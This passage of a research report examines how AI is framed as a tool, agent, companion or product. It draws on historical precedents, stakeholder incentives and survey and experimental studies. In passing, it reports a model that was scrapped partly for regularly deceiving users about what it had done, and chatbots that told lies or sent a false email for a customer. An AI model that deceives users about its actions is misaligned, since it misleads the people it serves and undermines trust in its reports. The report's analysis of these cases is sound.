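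Norton thinks the episode in Cincinnati did more than any other event to convince "motordom", as the car makers, dealers and motor clubs called themselves, that it had to change what people thought a street was for. A "jay" was an ignorant person from the country, and a "jay walker" was originally someone who got in the way of other people on the pavement. Motor clubs and safety campaigners applied the term to people who crossed the road in the wrong place. Boy Scouts handed out cards to tell pedestrians that they were jaywalking. At a parade in New York, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into him.

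Pedestrians and their defenders responded with "jay driver". The American Automobile Association offered $25 for an insult to use against reckless motorists, and "flivverboob" won. Neither term lasted. Norton explains that "jay driver" had no backer as powerful as motordom and didn't quite fit, because a car gave its owner too much power and sophistication to seem a simpleton.

Motordom also changed how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, a trade group, gave reporters blank forms to fill in after each accident. It used the completed forms to decide who was to blame, then sent statistics back to the papers. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, one of the group's leaders, had already said that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed a fashion for blaming 70 to 90 per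 cent of accidents on jaywalking, and he suspected a "smoke screen". In five large newspapers, Norton found 119 articles that used the word "jaywalking" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone.

Los Angeles turned the new meaning into rules that pedestrians largely followed. Its traffic commission, which car interests dominated, hired a Harvard doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft a code that took effect in January 1925. The code required downtown pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Pedestrians had ignored earlier rules, so the local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it publicised the code, partly through nightly talks on every radio station. The police then blew whistles at offenders, who returned to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Other cities copied the code. By 1930, according to Norton, most people agreed that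 busy streets were mainly for vehicles and that a pedestrian who obstructed them was a jaywalker.

This was closure by redefinition, because the problem had changed from fast cars to careless walking. Pedestrians now got much of the blame for their own injuries. The new meaning lasted. Around 1960 the writer Jane Jacobs observed that cities were still steadily sacrificing all but the most minimal needs of pedestrians.

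It is unclear how much motordom's campaign contributed to this. The historian Scott Bottles argues that the public in Los Angeles chose cars over mass transport. The automobile club's own representative admitted that pedestrian control was not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Norton also stresses that drivers could frighten people off the road. The Los Angeles code gave pedestrians the right to stop cars by raising a hand where there was no signal, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody got hurt because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

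### Car crashes: from the driver to the design

Drivers got much of the blame for road deaths in the following decades. Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time* that efforts to reduce deaths before the 1960s focused on better roads and more skilful drivers. Safety advocates often spoke of the "nut behind the wheel". Carmakers supported this work while making their vehicles bigger and faster. In 1956 Ford marketed a car on its safety features, and when it didn't sell, the industry stopped using safety in its advertising.

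Critics described the problem differently. In 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, wrote that ways to make cars safer were already well known. The lawyer Ralph Nader made a similar case that year, and in 1965 he published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He distinguished the car's impact with an object from a second impact, when the occupants are thrown against the interior. He told a Senate committee that drivers will always make mistakes, so engineers should protect people during the second impact.

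General Motors helped Nader's cause by accident. It had hired a lawyer, who engaged private detectives to find something that would discredit him. They asked his friends and relatives why he was not married. In February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate office building, and when the committee's chief counsel heard of it, he told the chairman that a strong safety bill was now almost certain to pass. General Motors' president apologised at a televised hearing, and Nader's book became a bestseller. The motor vehicle bill, which made the federal government responsible for regulating car safety, passed the Senate by 76 votes to none and the House by 317 to none. President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

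In the 1960s, American courts still disagreed about what a car was for. In 1964 a head-on collision drove the steering shaft of a Chevrolet Corvair into the head of its driver, Erling Larsen. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors replied that a car's intended use did not include collisions, so it had no duty to make one safer to crash in. One federal appeals court had accepted that argument in 1966, but another rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, where Judge Gibson (1968) called it "much too narrow and unrealistic". He cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in an accident that caused injury or death. The court held that because manufacturers could foresee such accidents, they had to take reasonable care to protect the people inside. It sent the case back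 to the trial court without deciding whether the Corvair was defective.

Suits of this kind have been a regular risk for carmakers since the early 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994). The driver remained responsible for causing a crash, but the maker could now be responsible for the extra injury caused by a poor design. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) describes how, in the mid-1990s, the accusation that air bags were killing dozens of people reopened the argument over safety devices that compensate for careless behaviour. Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) divides American traffic safety into four roughly successive approaches. Crashworthiness was the third, so it did not end the dispute either.

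### Social media: from neutral platform to defective design

Social media companies long benefited from being seen as carriers of other people's words. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users post. Under this framing, responsibility for a harmful post rests mainly with its author. Lawyers for states and families tried to avoid this obstacle by suing over design, arguing that the harm came from features the companies had built to keep children on their apps, regardless of who wrote the posts.

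The design argument had produced verdicts worth $375 million by June 2026 (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, which had accused Facebook and Instagram of being addictive and dangerous to children (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety settlement*, 2026). Meta also agreed to overhaul both apps (Deese, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, 2026).

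The settlement moved responsibility towards the company but did not close the dispute, because a settlement ends a case without a judge or jury deciding whether the product was defective. Meta (2026) presented the agreement as part of its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens", and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures because teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. That wording presents Meta as a partner of parents in solving an industry-wide problem, rather than the maker of a dangerous product. By contrast, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal a "weak payoff attempt", according to Eastman (2026) in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*.

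Regardless of how the case ended, similar claims have continued. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of the accusations resembled those against Meta.

### What the four disputes have in common

| Dispute | Rival meanings | What closed it | Who then got the blame | Did it reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
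| Computers, from 1946 | Thinking brain or obedient machine | No single event; the industry's campaign helped | Programmers, sellers and managers | Yes, by 1977; much of the public had never agreed |
| City streets, 1910s and 1920s | Space for everyone or road for cars | Motordom's campaign and the 1925 Los Angeles code | Pedestrians | Little sign of it by about 1960 |
| Car crashes, 1960s | Driver error or unsafe design | The 1966 law, followed by court rulings | Makers as well as drivers | Partly, over air bags in the 1990s |
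| Social media, to 2026 | Neutral platform or addictive product | Not yet closed, despite Meta's settlement | Increasingly the company | Still open |

In all four disputes, how people described the technology helped determine who was at fault. In 1910, a driver who hit a child was seen as having used the street wrongly, but by 1930 people could blame the same accident on the child for playing where only cars belonged. General Motors similarly argued that crashing was not an intended use of a car, so the maker was not responsible for what happened in a crash.

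Organised groups had the advantage, as Klein and Kleinman would expect. Motordom could pay for campaigns, draft laws and supply newspapers with statistics, while pedestrians were numerous but scattered. But money was not enough for General Motors, which was far richer than Nader, because he had a Senate committee that would hear him and a scandal that made people listen. The states could likewise bring a case against Meta on a scale that few families could have managed alone.

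Technical facts mattered most when some group had a use for them. Engineers explained in 1946 that ENIAC did not think, but companies campaigned on that point only when they needed to sell computers to offices where people were nervous about them. In 1959, seven years before Congress acted, Moynihan wrote that people knew how to build safer cars. The facts also limited what a campaign could achieve. IBM's reassurance would have been harder to believe if the companies in the 1961 study had laid off half the affected employees.

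Reopening the dispute about cars changed who was blamed for harm more than it changed the car's place in society. The 1966 law did not return the street to children, and nobody in the Larsen case doubted that cars belonged on the road. AI could follow a similar course, with people agreeing that a chatbot is a commercial product and then arguing for decades about which harms its maker should pay for.

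### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Computers are the closest precedent, but the argument that helped to settle that dispute doesn't fit language models. Writing in *Fortune* in 1964, Burck described machines for which people wrote every rule "in minute and comprehensive detail". Developers train a language model and don't write the rules by which it composes a particular sentence, so a company that still calls its chatbot a tool needs a different reason from Burck's.

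Unlike a car, a chatbot can also tell each user what it is, and its developer can easily change that description, as the Lily experiment showed. In the 1920s, people learned about jaywalking from newspapers, motor clubs and Boy Scouts. Chatbot users can form their own view after months of conversation, whatever the company advertises. None of the earlier disputes was mainly about whether a machine could be a friend, so they offer little guidance on the companion framing.

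AI is also changing faster than these technologies did. "Jaywalker" took about twenty years to go from an obscure insult to a conventional term, and cars did essentially the same job throughout. Chatbots went from answering questions to operating browsers and email accounts within a few years. A court or legislature may therefore settle on a description that suits current products, but companies may be selling something quite different by the time the rule takes effect.

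The choice of cases may also make the theory look stronger than it is. Historians tend to study technologies that people fought over, so a list like this is unlikely to include one whose purpose was obvious from the start. Norton took his approach from Pinch and Bijker, so his study illustrates their theory but does not test it independently. All four disputes took place in the United States, where lawsuits and private campaigns play an unusually large role. A fairer test would be to choose technologies without knowing how their disputes ended, then count how often the best-organised group got its way against the technical evidence.

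## Which groups promote each framing, and what do they gain?

AI companies now mostly promote the agent framing, but they use the other two when it suits them. Some policy researchers would rather call AI systems products. People in relationships with chatbots call them companions, and journalists often repeat whichever description is most vivid. Every group gains something from its preferred description, but companies are best able to make theirs last because they build the systems and can change them.

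### Academics, companies and policymakers in education

Direct evidence on who shapes the meaning of AI comes from research on education. In *Methodology, Legend, and Rhetoric*, Eynon and Young (2020) applied Pinch and Bijker's theory to AI for lifelong learning. They interviewed 34 prominent people (12 from universities, 12 from companies and 10 from policy bodies) and read policy documents and company websites. They found a different technological frame in each group.

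Academics, whose field was more than 30 years old, treated AI as a methodology for finding out how people learn, partly by modelling what a student knows and misunderstands. Companies treated AI as what Eynon and Young call a legend, a popular old story with some truth in it. Several company interviewees said openly that the term "AI" helped sell their products. Policymakers used AI as rhetoric to signal that their country had a modern education system, although one admitted, "There isn't much policy around it".

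Companies and academics framed tutoring programs differently, and their designs differed too. Companies left out much of the detailed modelling because they needed reliable products at a reasonable cost. Their programs adapted to groups of learners who behaved alike, rather than to each person. One company interviewee described some supposedly personalised products as "lipstick on various pigs". Companies judged success by the system's performance and by revenue, while academics cared about what people learned.

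Eynon and Young judge commercial practice the most powerful, for several reasons. Academics' designs rarely reached everyday teaching because the designs were complex and academics had few links with industry. Governments invested little and largely left the agenda to the market. Companies were also collecting learner data that academics struggled to get. One policy interviewee said that big corporations had pressed governments in rich and poor countries to see technology as the answer, and that countries had often wasted money as a result.

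This is a judgement about where things were heading, since Eynon and Young did not measure influence and interviewed people before ChatGPT existed. They also chose the three groups in advance and left out learners. Klein and Kleinman's objection that a study that starts with prominent people will find that prominent people matter applies here too. Still, the interviews show that companies described AI in the way that sold it and then built products to match, while the other two groups had little effect on what people could buy.

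### AI companies

Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots have moved towards the agent framing. OpenAI's July 2025 launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, said that ChatGPT "now thinks and acts", choosing from "a toolbox of agentic skills". In this description, the skills are the tools and ChatGPT uses them. A year later, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, said the company wanted to build "your own personal agent" to help with everything in a person's life, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

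OpenAI introduced personal AI agents called Dots on 29 September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared a Dot to the AI helpers in films and to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The analyst Benedict Evans thought the launch video's messages were "rather confused". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) quotes his complaint that it combined "childish anthropomorphism" with examples for software engineers and wedding planning. OpenAI was selling the same product to people who wanted different things from it.

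Meta used all three framings at once. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay about an agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf", which Osmonbekov (2026) described as a more domestic vision than its competitors'. Meta launched the product, Muse, in September. Its *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls Muse a personal AI agent that "actually does the work", but also says that talking to Muse is just like messaging another person and that it remembers details its user mentioned only once. Users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Developers of companions also use these features. Meta also says that each person "stays in control" of their Muse, as they would with a tool.

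The claim of control has some basis in Muse's design. Meta says that Muse requests the user's approval before it sends an email or buys something, and that a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. But calling Muse an agent while saying it is under control is also convenient for Meta. The company can advertise the good price its agent negotiated for a car, and can point out that the user approved the email if Muse sends a foolish one.

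The agent framing also supports a new source of income. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps (Bell, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, 2026). If Muse orders a sofa for someone, Meta has a transaction to charge for, which it would not have if a chatbot only recommended the sofa. OpenAI instead launched Dots for paying subscribers. Both companies need users to grant access to their email, calendars and payments, and people may do that more readily if they think of the product as an assistant with a job to do.

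Calling a product an agent also invites questions about its character. Buyers don't usually ask whether a word processor is honest, but they have good reason to ask this about a chief of staff. The day before the Dots launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Newsroom America reports that Altman and other executives took care to reassure people that Dots would use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much better aligned.

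OpenAI has been less consistent about the companion framing. In October 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would support mature content for age-verified adults, but it abandoned the plan in March 2026. According to *Large Language Lovers*, this was partly because of concern about emotional over-attachment and companies' power over users' intimate conversations. A company can give a general-purpose chatbot a companion's memory and warm manner without marketing it as a romantic partner.

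### Researchers who say "product" and researchers who warn of agents

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues against the companies' vocabulary, mainly because a sentence such as "AI makes a decision" leaves out the people who chose the training data, set the thresholds and decided to act on the output. Responsibility looks less clear when a company says that its system decided than when it says that it configured and sold a model with known limitations. Human-like words also make poor specifications. A government buyer who asks for a system that can "see an apple" specifies much less than one who states the lighting, required accuracy and acceptable error rate.

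Brookings describes AI systems as engineered products and recommends that laws use verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank", keep "decide" for people and institutions, and name the company responsible for each step. Researchers concerned with accountability benefit from this framing because it means a regulator always has somebody to question. In 1997, Shneiderman similarly objected that talk of autonomous agents led newspapers to blame the computer.

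The recommended verbs suit a program that sorts job applications better than one that books flights. In the missed-flight example, nobody at the company chose the particular lie, and "ranked" doesn't describe what the chatbot did. Brookings acknowledges that "agent" has a legitimate technical meaning, a system that selects actions to do well on some measure. It objects to marketers and policymakers who use the word to imply an open-ended independence that developers have not built.

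Some safety researchers use the agent framing to warn about losing control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2024 of the threat from "digital beings that are more intelligent than ourselves" and said we have no idea whether we can stay in control. *From paperclips to bombs*, which traces the debate over AI risk, quotes him as a leading supporter of the argument that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. "Beings" is a stronger word than "agents". People who accept it will see loss of control as a separate danger from misuse, and these researchers want governments to take that danger seriously.

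Companies and safety researchers can therefore both describe AI systems as agents, companies to attract customers and researchers to demand restraint. This framing weakens accountability, as Brookings argues it does, only if people blame the machine and not its maker. People who believe that an AI system pursues its own goals may instead conclude that its maker needs closer supervision, just as we expect more of the owner of a large dog than of the owner of a bicycle.

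### Politicians and journalists

Politicians have often promoted AI without saying much about what kind of thing it is. The social scientist Frans af Malmborg studied how politicians in the Nordic countries and the European Union discuss it. The University of Agder's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises his conclusion that politicians of all parties and countries called for more AI and presented it as the solution to most problems, while the governance behind it was weak. This resembles the rhetoric that Eynon and Young found in education policy. Politicians gain a modern image, which doesn't depend on whether they call AI a tool or an agent. Their laws can still use human-like language. Brookings notes that some legislative texts describe tools that "make" consequential decisions.

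Journalists need short, vivid descriptions. Brookings criticises headlines in which AI systems "lie", "scheme" or "want" things. Reporters also take words from the companies they cover, because the company's own term is the easiest choice when writing about a product launch. CBS News and Axios both put "personal" and "agent" in their headlines about Dots and Muse, much as reporters in the 1920s relied on the car industry's accident statistics.

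Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tested a Dot, which appeared as a soft blue cloud named Kicker. By Newsroom America's account, Kicker turned down a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule and found a lease for an insurance form. Newton estimated that it did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his own effort. He also wrote that the risks to privacy, security and safety were real. His own experience, rather than an advertisement, gave him grounds for describing Kicker as a worker.

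Journalism can also give space to critics. Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* examines the French press and social media between 2012 and 2022. Digital companies and the government influenced how people discussed AI, but other groups put forward views that differed from the dominant ones.

### People in relationships with chatbots

The people with the most to gain from the companion framing may be those who already have an AI companion. Between October and December 2025, University of Toronto researchers collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members, interviewed 13 people and ran a survey for *Large Language Lovers*. They kept 43 of the 502 survey responses after removing spam and poor-quality answers.

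None of the 13 people had set out to find a romantic partner. Some began by using the chatbot for job applications or creative writing, and one remembered approaching it as "an interesting tool". Their framing changed as they used it, though no company had marketed it to them as a romantic partner. They reported less loneliness, a place free from judgement and help in dealing with trauma. Recognition also mattered to them, because strangers had told some of them that they were mentally ill. One person told family members that the AI was for business, so anyone counting how that household described the AI would have recorded it as a tool.

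Members of these communities disagreed about what their companions were. One interviewee described two camps, those who think "it's only a machine" and those who think there is "a little bit more". Forum moderators also influenced which questions researchers could ask. The researchers removed questions about how human the companion seemed from the survey versions they posted in two of the forums, after concerns that these questions implied AI consciousness.

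Changes made by the companies disrupted the relationships more than any other outside influence. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, with little warning. Many people had valued GPT-4o for its humour and spontaneity, and afterwards they described their companions as "lobotomized", "censored" or silenced. The researchers used software to score the forum's emotional tone each day. Posts had been getting slightly more positive and more confident before the release. The immediate change was fairly small, but posts then became steadily more negative and disempowered. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, although the interviews also suggest that the release caused the change. Some people preferred the new model, including one who was glad that her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

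Many people responded by trying to make their companion independent of the company. They kept documents recording its personality and their shared history, and some used these to recreate it on a competitor's system, which they called "porting". Someone who ports a companion from ChatGPT to Claude treats it as a pattern of behaviour that can continue on another company's model. OpenAI can withdraw its own model but has no obvious way to stop people from porting their companions.

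Survey respondents ranked themselves as the greatest influence on the relationship, followed by the companion and then the AI company. The difference between their own influence and the company's was statistically significant, but the difference between the companion's and the company's was not. So they did not feel powerless in everyday use, even though a company could upset the relationship with a single update. The survey was small and recruited from communities that already welcomed such relationships, so it isn't good evidence of how most chatbot users feel.

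### How a metaphor reaches a law or a court

A description that starts with a few experts or a marketing department can end up affecting a court case. Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher, collected 55 descriptions of AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, including "brain", "slave" and "weapon". Tool, agent, companion and product are also on the list, and he describes the issues each of these brings to policymakers' attention. "Tool" suggests questions about reliability and engineering, "agent" questions about incentives and surprising interactions between systems, and "companion" questions about privacy, deception and excessive trust. "Product" suggests consumer safety rules, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system and violations of rights that don't look like harm to a consumer.

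Maas identifies five stages at which such a description can have an effect:

- **Innovation.** Engineers and investors are drawn to some descriptions more than others. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
- **Research.** The description affects which academic disciplines study the technology and which risks they look for.
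- **The policy agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by stressing the terrible injuries these weapons cause. The same approach worked less well against "killer robots".
- **Policymaking.** The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict like land or sea. This helped to expand its role in cybersecurity and to create US Cyber Command.
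- **Legislation and judgment.** Lawmakers write definitions, and judges compare the new technology with something the law already covers.

A vague term such as "ethical AI" can help build support for a law because groups with different aims can each interpret it in their own way. In court, however, the choice of comparison may affect who wins. People suing the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called the programs "sophisticated collage tools". Some critics replied that such a program is more like an art inspector who takes every measurement of a painting, which would make its training lawful or put it outside copyright altogether. Judges rely on comparisons because familiar categories are comfortable, extending an old rule takes less work than writing a new one, and an analogy lets them decide a case without going back to first principles. The Regulatory Review's *Why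 Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports that Maas thinks regulators and courts probably can't avoid such comparisons.

Companies know that these labels have legal effects. Maas notes that social media businesses resisted the term "media company" and preferred "technology company", a label that could put them under different rules. He adds that courts in many countries give the words of a statute their ordinary meaning. If a law uses the term "AI agent" without defining it, a judge may therefore rely on a meaning the public learned partly from advertisements for personal agents.

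Maas takes his examples from different technologies and doesn't follow one metaphor through all five stages, so his review shows that each stage can happen, but not how often a description goes through all of them. In an experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement than people who read about it as a "virus". Most people in both groups still chose law enforcement, which suggests that the metaphor had a limited effect.

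### Who has the power to make a framing last?

The groups differ more in what they can do than in how strongly they hold their views.

| Group | Description it tends to use | What it gains | How it can make the description last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Agent, with features of a companion and assurances of control | Fees, subscriptions and access to people's accounts | Designing, naming and changing the product |
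| Accountability researchers | Product | A company or institution that regulators can question | Advising lawmakers |
| Some safety researchers | Agent, as a warning | Attention to the danger of losing control | Publishing and warning governments |
| Politicians | Whatever signals progress | A modern image | Passing laws and spending public money |
| Journalists | Vivid, human-like terms | Stories that people want to read | Choosing headlines and whom to quote |
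| People in relationships with chatbots | Companion | Support and recognition | Writing instructions, changing supplier and protesting together |

Companies can act without anyone's agreement. Meta decides that Muse has a name and an avatar, though users may choose them. It also decides what Muse remembers and when it asks for approval. Other groups have to persuade somebody before anything changes. A Brookings researcher, for example, has to persuade a legislator, who then needs a majority to pass a law.

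Lawsuits give outsiders some power to force a response. Groups can use them more easily if they have money, legal expertise and an injury that a court will recognise. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had the money and expertise, and claimed such an injury. A person whose AI companion changed its manner overnight may have suffered badly, but it is harder to say what they could sue for, and complaining on Reddit gave them no formal say in the next update.

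People affected by AI systems that others chose to use hardly appear in the debate. An airline employee who receives a false email from a customer's chatbot has an interest in whether the law treats the email as the customer's own words, but never agreed to deal with an AI system. Children whose parents give them chatbots are in a similar position. Researchers can also leave out affected people. Eynon and Young's interviewees, apart from those at international organisations, were based mainly in Britain, the United States and the rest of Europe. Nine of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* said that model changes had significantly affected their relationships, but the researchers did not interview the participants' relatives.

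### Self-interest or sincere belief?

Some groups may promote a framing because they gain from it. This explanation fits Meta quite well, since the company describes Muse as an agent when explaining its benefits and stresses the user's control when explaining its safety. It also fits the company interviewees who told Eynon and Young that they talked about AI partly for marketing.

But some of the same interviewees believed what they were selling. One said that any hype had a basis, because better algorithms and more data had produced real results. As far as his account shows, Newton had no share in Dots' revenue, but he was still impressed. People with AI companions often faced ridicule for their view or kept it secret, which is hard to explain as self-interest, although they also found comfort in it.

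Sincerity and self-interest are difficult to separate, because people get their technological frame from the same work that pays their wages. Eynon and Young similarly say that groups' descriptions match their agendas "whether conscious or not". One way to tell the two apart is to see whether a group changes its framing when its interests change but the technology doesn't. For example, if courts held Meta responsible for every purchase its "agent" made, and Meta then began to call Muse a shopping tool without changing how it worked, self-interest would be the better explanation.

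## What do the public think AI is, and can a message change their minds?

The public has not settled on one description of AI. A short message can change what people believe about an AI system's mental abilities, at least for a few minutes, but it has less effect on how much they rely on its answers. The evidence on how people use AI seems to conflict. In several surveys, a quarter or more of people say they use chatbots for company or emotional support, but in one company's records, companionship and role-play account for fewer than one conversation in 200.

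### What people compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. People often struggle to explain what they think of a complicated technology, so the researchers hoped a comparison would reveal assumptions that a direct question would miss. They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of twelve months. After removing 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 usable metaphors, which they grouped with software and then by hand.

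The answers included 20 common metaphors. The most popular, "tool" and "brain", each accounted for only 10% of answers, followed by "search engine" with 9%, and "assistant" and "robot" with 8% each. Only 2% compared AI to a friend. Another 0.5% compared it to a thief, including one person who explained that "It's basically plagiarism". Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together made up a little under a third of the answers, so the tool framing was common but far from a majority view. Many answers don't fit a single framing. One person who compared AI to a personal assistant said you can delegate tasks to it but it is prone to mistakes, which could describe an agent or an unreliable tool.

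To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words. Take the answer "AI is a teacher". The program hides the word "AI" and has the model estimate how likely "he", "she" and "it" are to fill the gap. The score is

log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

where P is the probability of each word. "He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so the score is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. A comparison with a library usually scores below zero. The researchers then worked out what percentage of each month's metaphors counted as human-like. They also scored warmth and competence, by measuring how close each metaphor's meaning was to lists of words that people associate with those qualities or their opposites.

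The human-likeness Americans attributed to AI rose by 34% over the study and the warmth by 41%, while the competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share who compared it to a tool did not change significantly.

The scores measure the words people chose, which may not match their beliefs. "Thief" counts as a human-like metaphor, but someone who calls AI a thief may mean the company that copied the pictures. A person who compares AI to a professor "because it always has the answer" may mean only that it is well informed. The researchers also asked for a metaphor for how AI works. If they had asked what AI is like to talk to, more people might have answered "friend" and fewer "search engine".

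The metaphors helped to predict how much people trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, time and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to describe AI in human terms. Older Americans and Americans of colour also tended to trust AI more, but women trusted it less than men did.

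### Opinion in 2026

Cheng and colleagues' study ended in August 2024, almost a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and two years before Muse and Dots, so it is best treated as a baseline. More recent surveys used different questions, so they can't extend its trend, but they show that a substantial minority of people now interact socially with chatbots.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) estimated in *The Rise of AI Companions* that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It surveyed 1,000 of these people, whom it called "AI companion users". Among them, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person and 59% that it gives them the support they need. Yet only 31%, equivalent to about 8% of American adults online, considered their chatbot a friend. Another 15% said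 the relationship was "more complicated" than that, and more than half chose neither description.

Cheng and colleagues' 2% and the figure from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, about four times as high, measure different things, so they don't show that belief in AI friendship has grown that much. Cheng's participants had to think of a friend unprompted, as the best comparison for how AI works, while the Elon researchers asked people who already used chatbots socially whether theirs was a friend. Even among these users, more than a third thought their chatbot agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness.

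Age seems to matter a good deal. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of young adults thought romantic companionship with AI would improve human happiness over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. The question was about other people's future happiness, so someone could say yes without wanting an AI partner or thinking that a chatbot can love.

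Many polls measure only whether people welcome AI. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports Gallup's finding that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, although trust varies widely. This shows little about what people think AI is, since one person can be optimistic about a useful tool and another about a new kind of friend.

### What a five-minute video can change

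Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether the messages that companies and journalists spread cause people's beliefs, because researchers decide at random who receives which message. Allison Chen and colleagues ran two such experiments, which they describe in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*.

In November 2024, researchers showed short videos about language models to American adults with no special knowledge of AI or computing. One presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and basic explanation of how models learn from data. A fourth group watched nothing.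 All 470 participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, to what extent language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups together. The effect varied by type of capacity:

| Type of capacity | After the companion video | Other groups |
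|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering or reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that includes having intentions and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left those five out of the analysis, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what they had heard.

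The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. Ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale, but cognitive ratings were well above it and still didn't fall. A company that has presented its chatbot as a friend may therefore find it hard to undo that impression by calling it a tool, though the researchers did not test showing people one message after the other.

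People who watched the tool video trusted what language models produce more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), with the other two groups in between. The tool video's viewers were also more confident than people who watched no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted. This may be because most people expect a tool to work.

This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people who used warmer and more human-like metaphors trusted AI more. Trust may come first, making people who already rely on AI more inclined to call it a wise friend. The two studies may also have measured different kinds of trust. Chen and colleagues asked about a model's outputs, and people can enjoy a friend's company and still check what that friend says about medicine.

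The effects were small. The companion video moved the overall average by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and its viewers still rated emotional capacities close to the bottom. It made people slightly less sure that a language model has no intentions, but didn't convince many of them that it has any. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the agent and companion framings, because the companion video presented language models as having both agency and a social role.

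### From belief to reliance

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a task. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, each after reading a response from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one described scuba diving at the sunken city of Port Royal as possible and then as completely banned. The researchers counted a participant as relying on Theta when the participant's answer matched Theta's.

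The companion video again raised people's ratings of mental capacities, but the videos made almost no difference to overall reliance. Participants agreed with Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video, and the differences were not statistically significant. The consistency of a response mattered much more, with people agreeing with 85% of consistent responses and 62% of contradictory ones. They were no more likely to reject false answers than true ones, presumably because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory.

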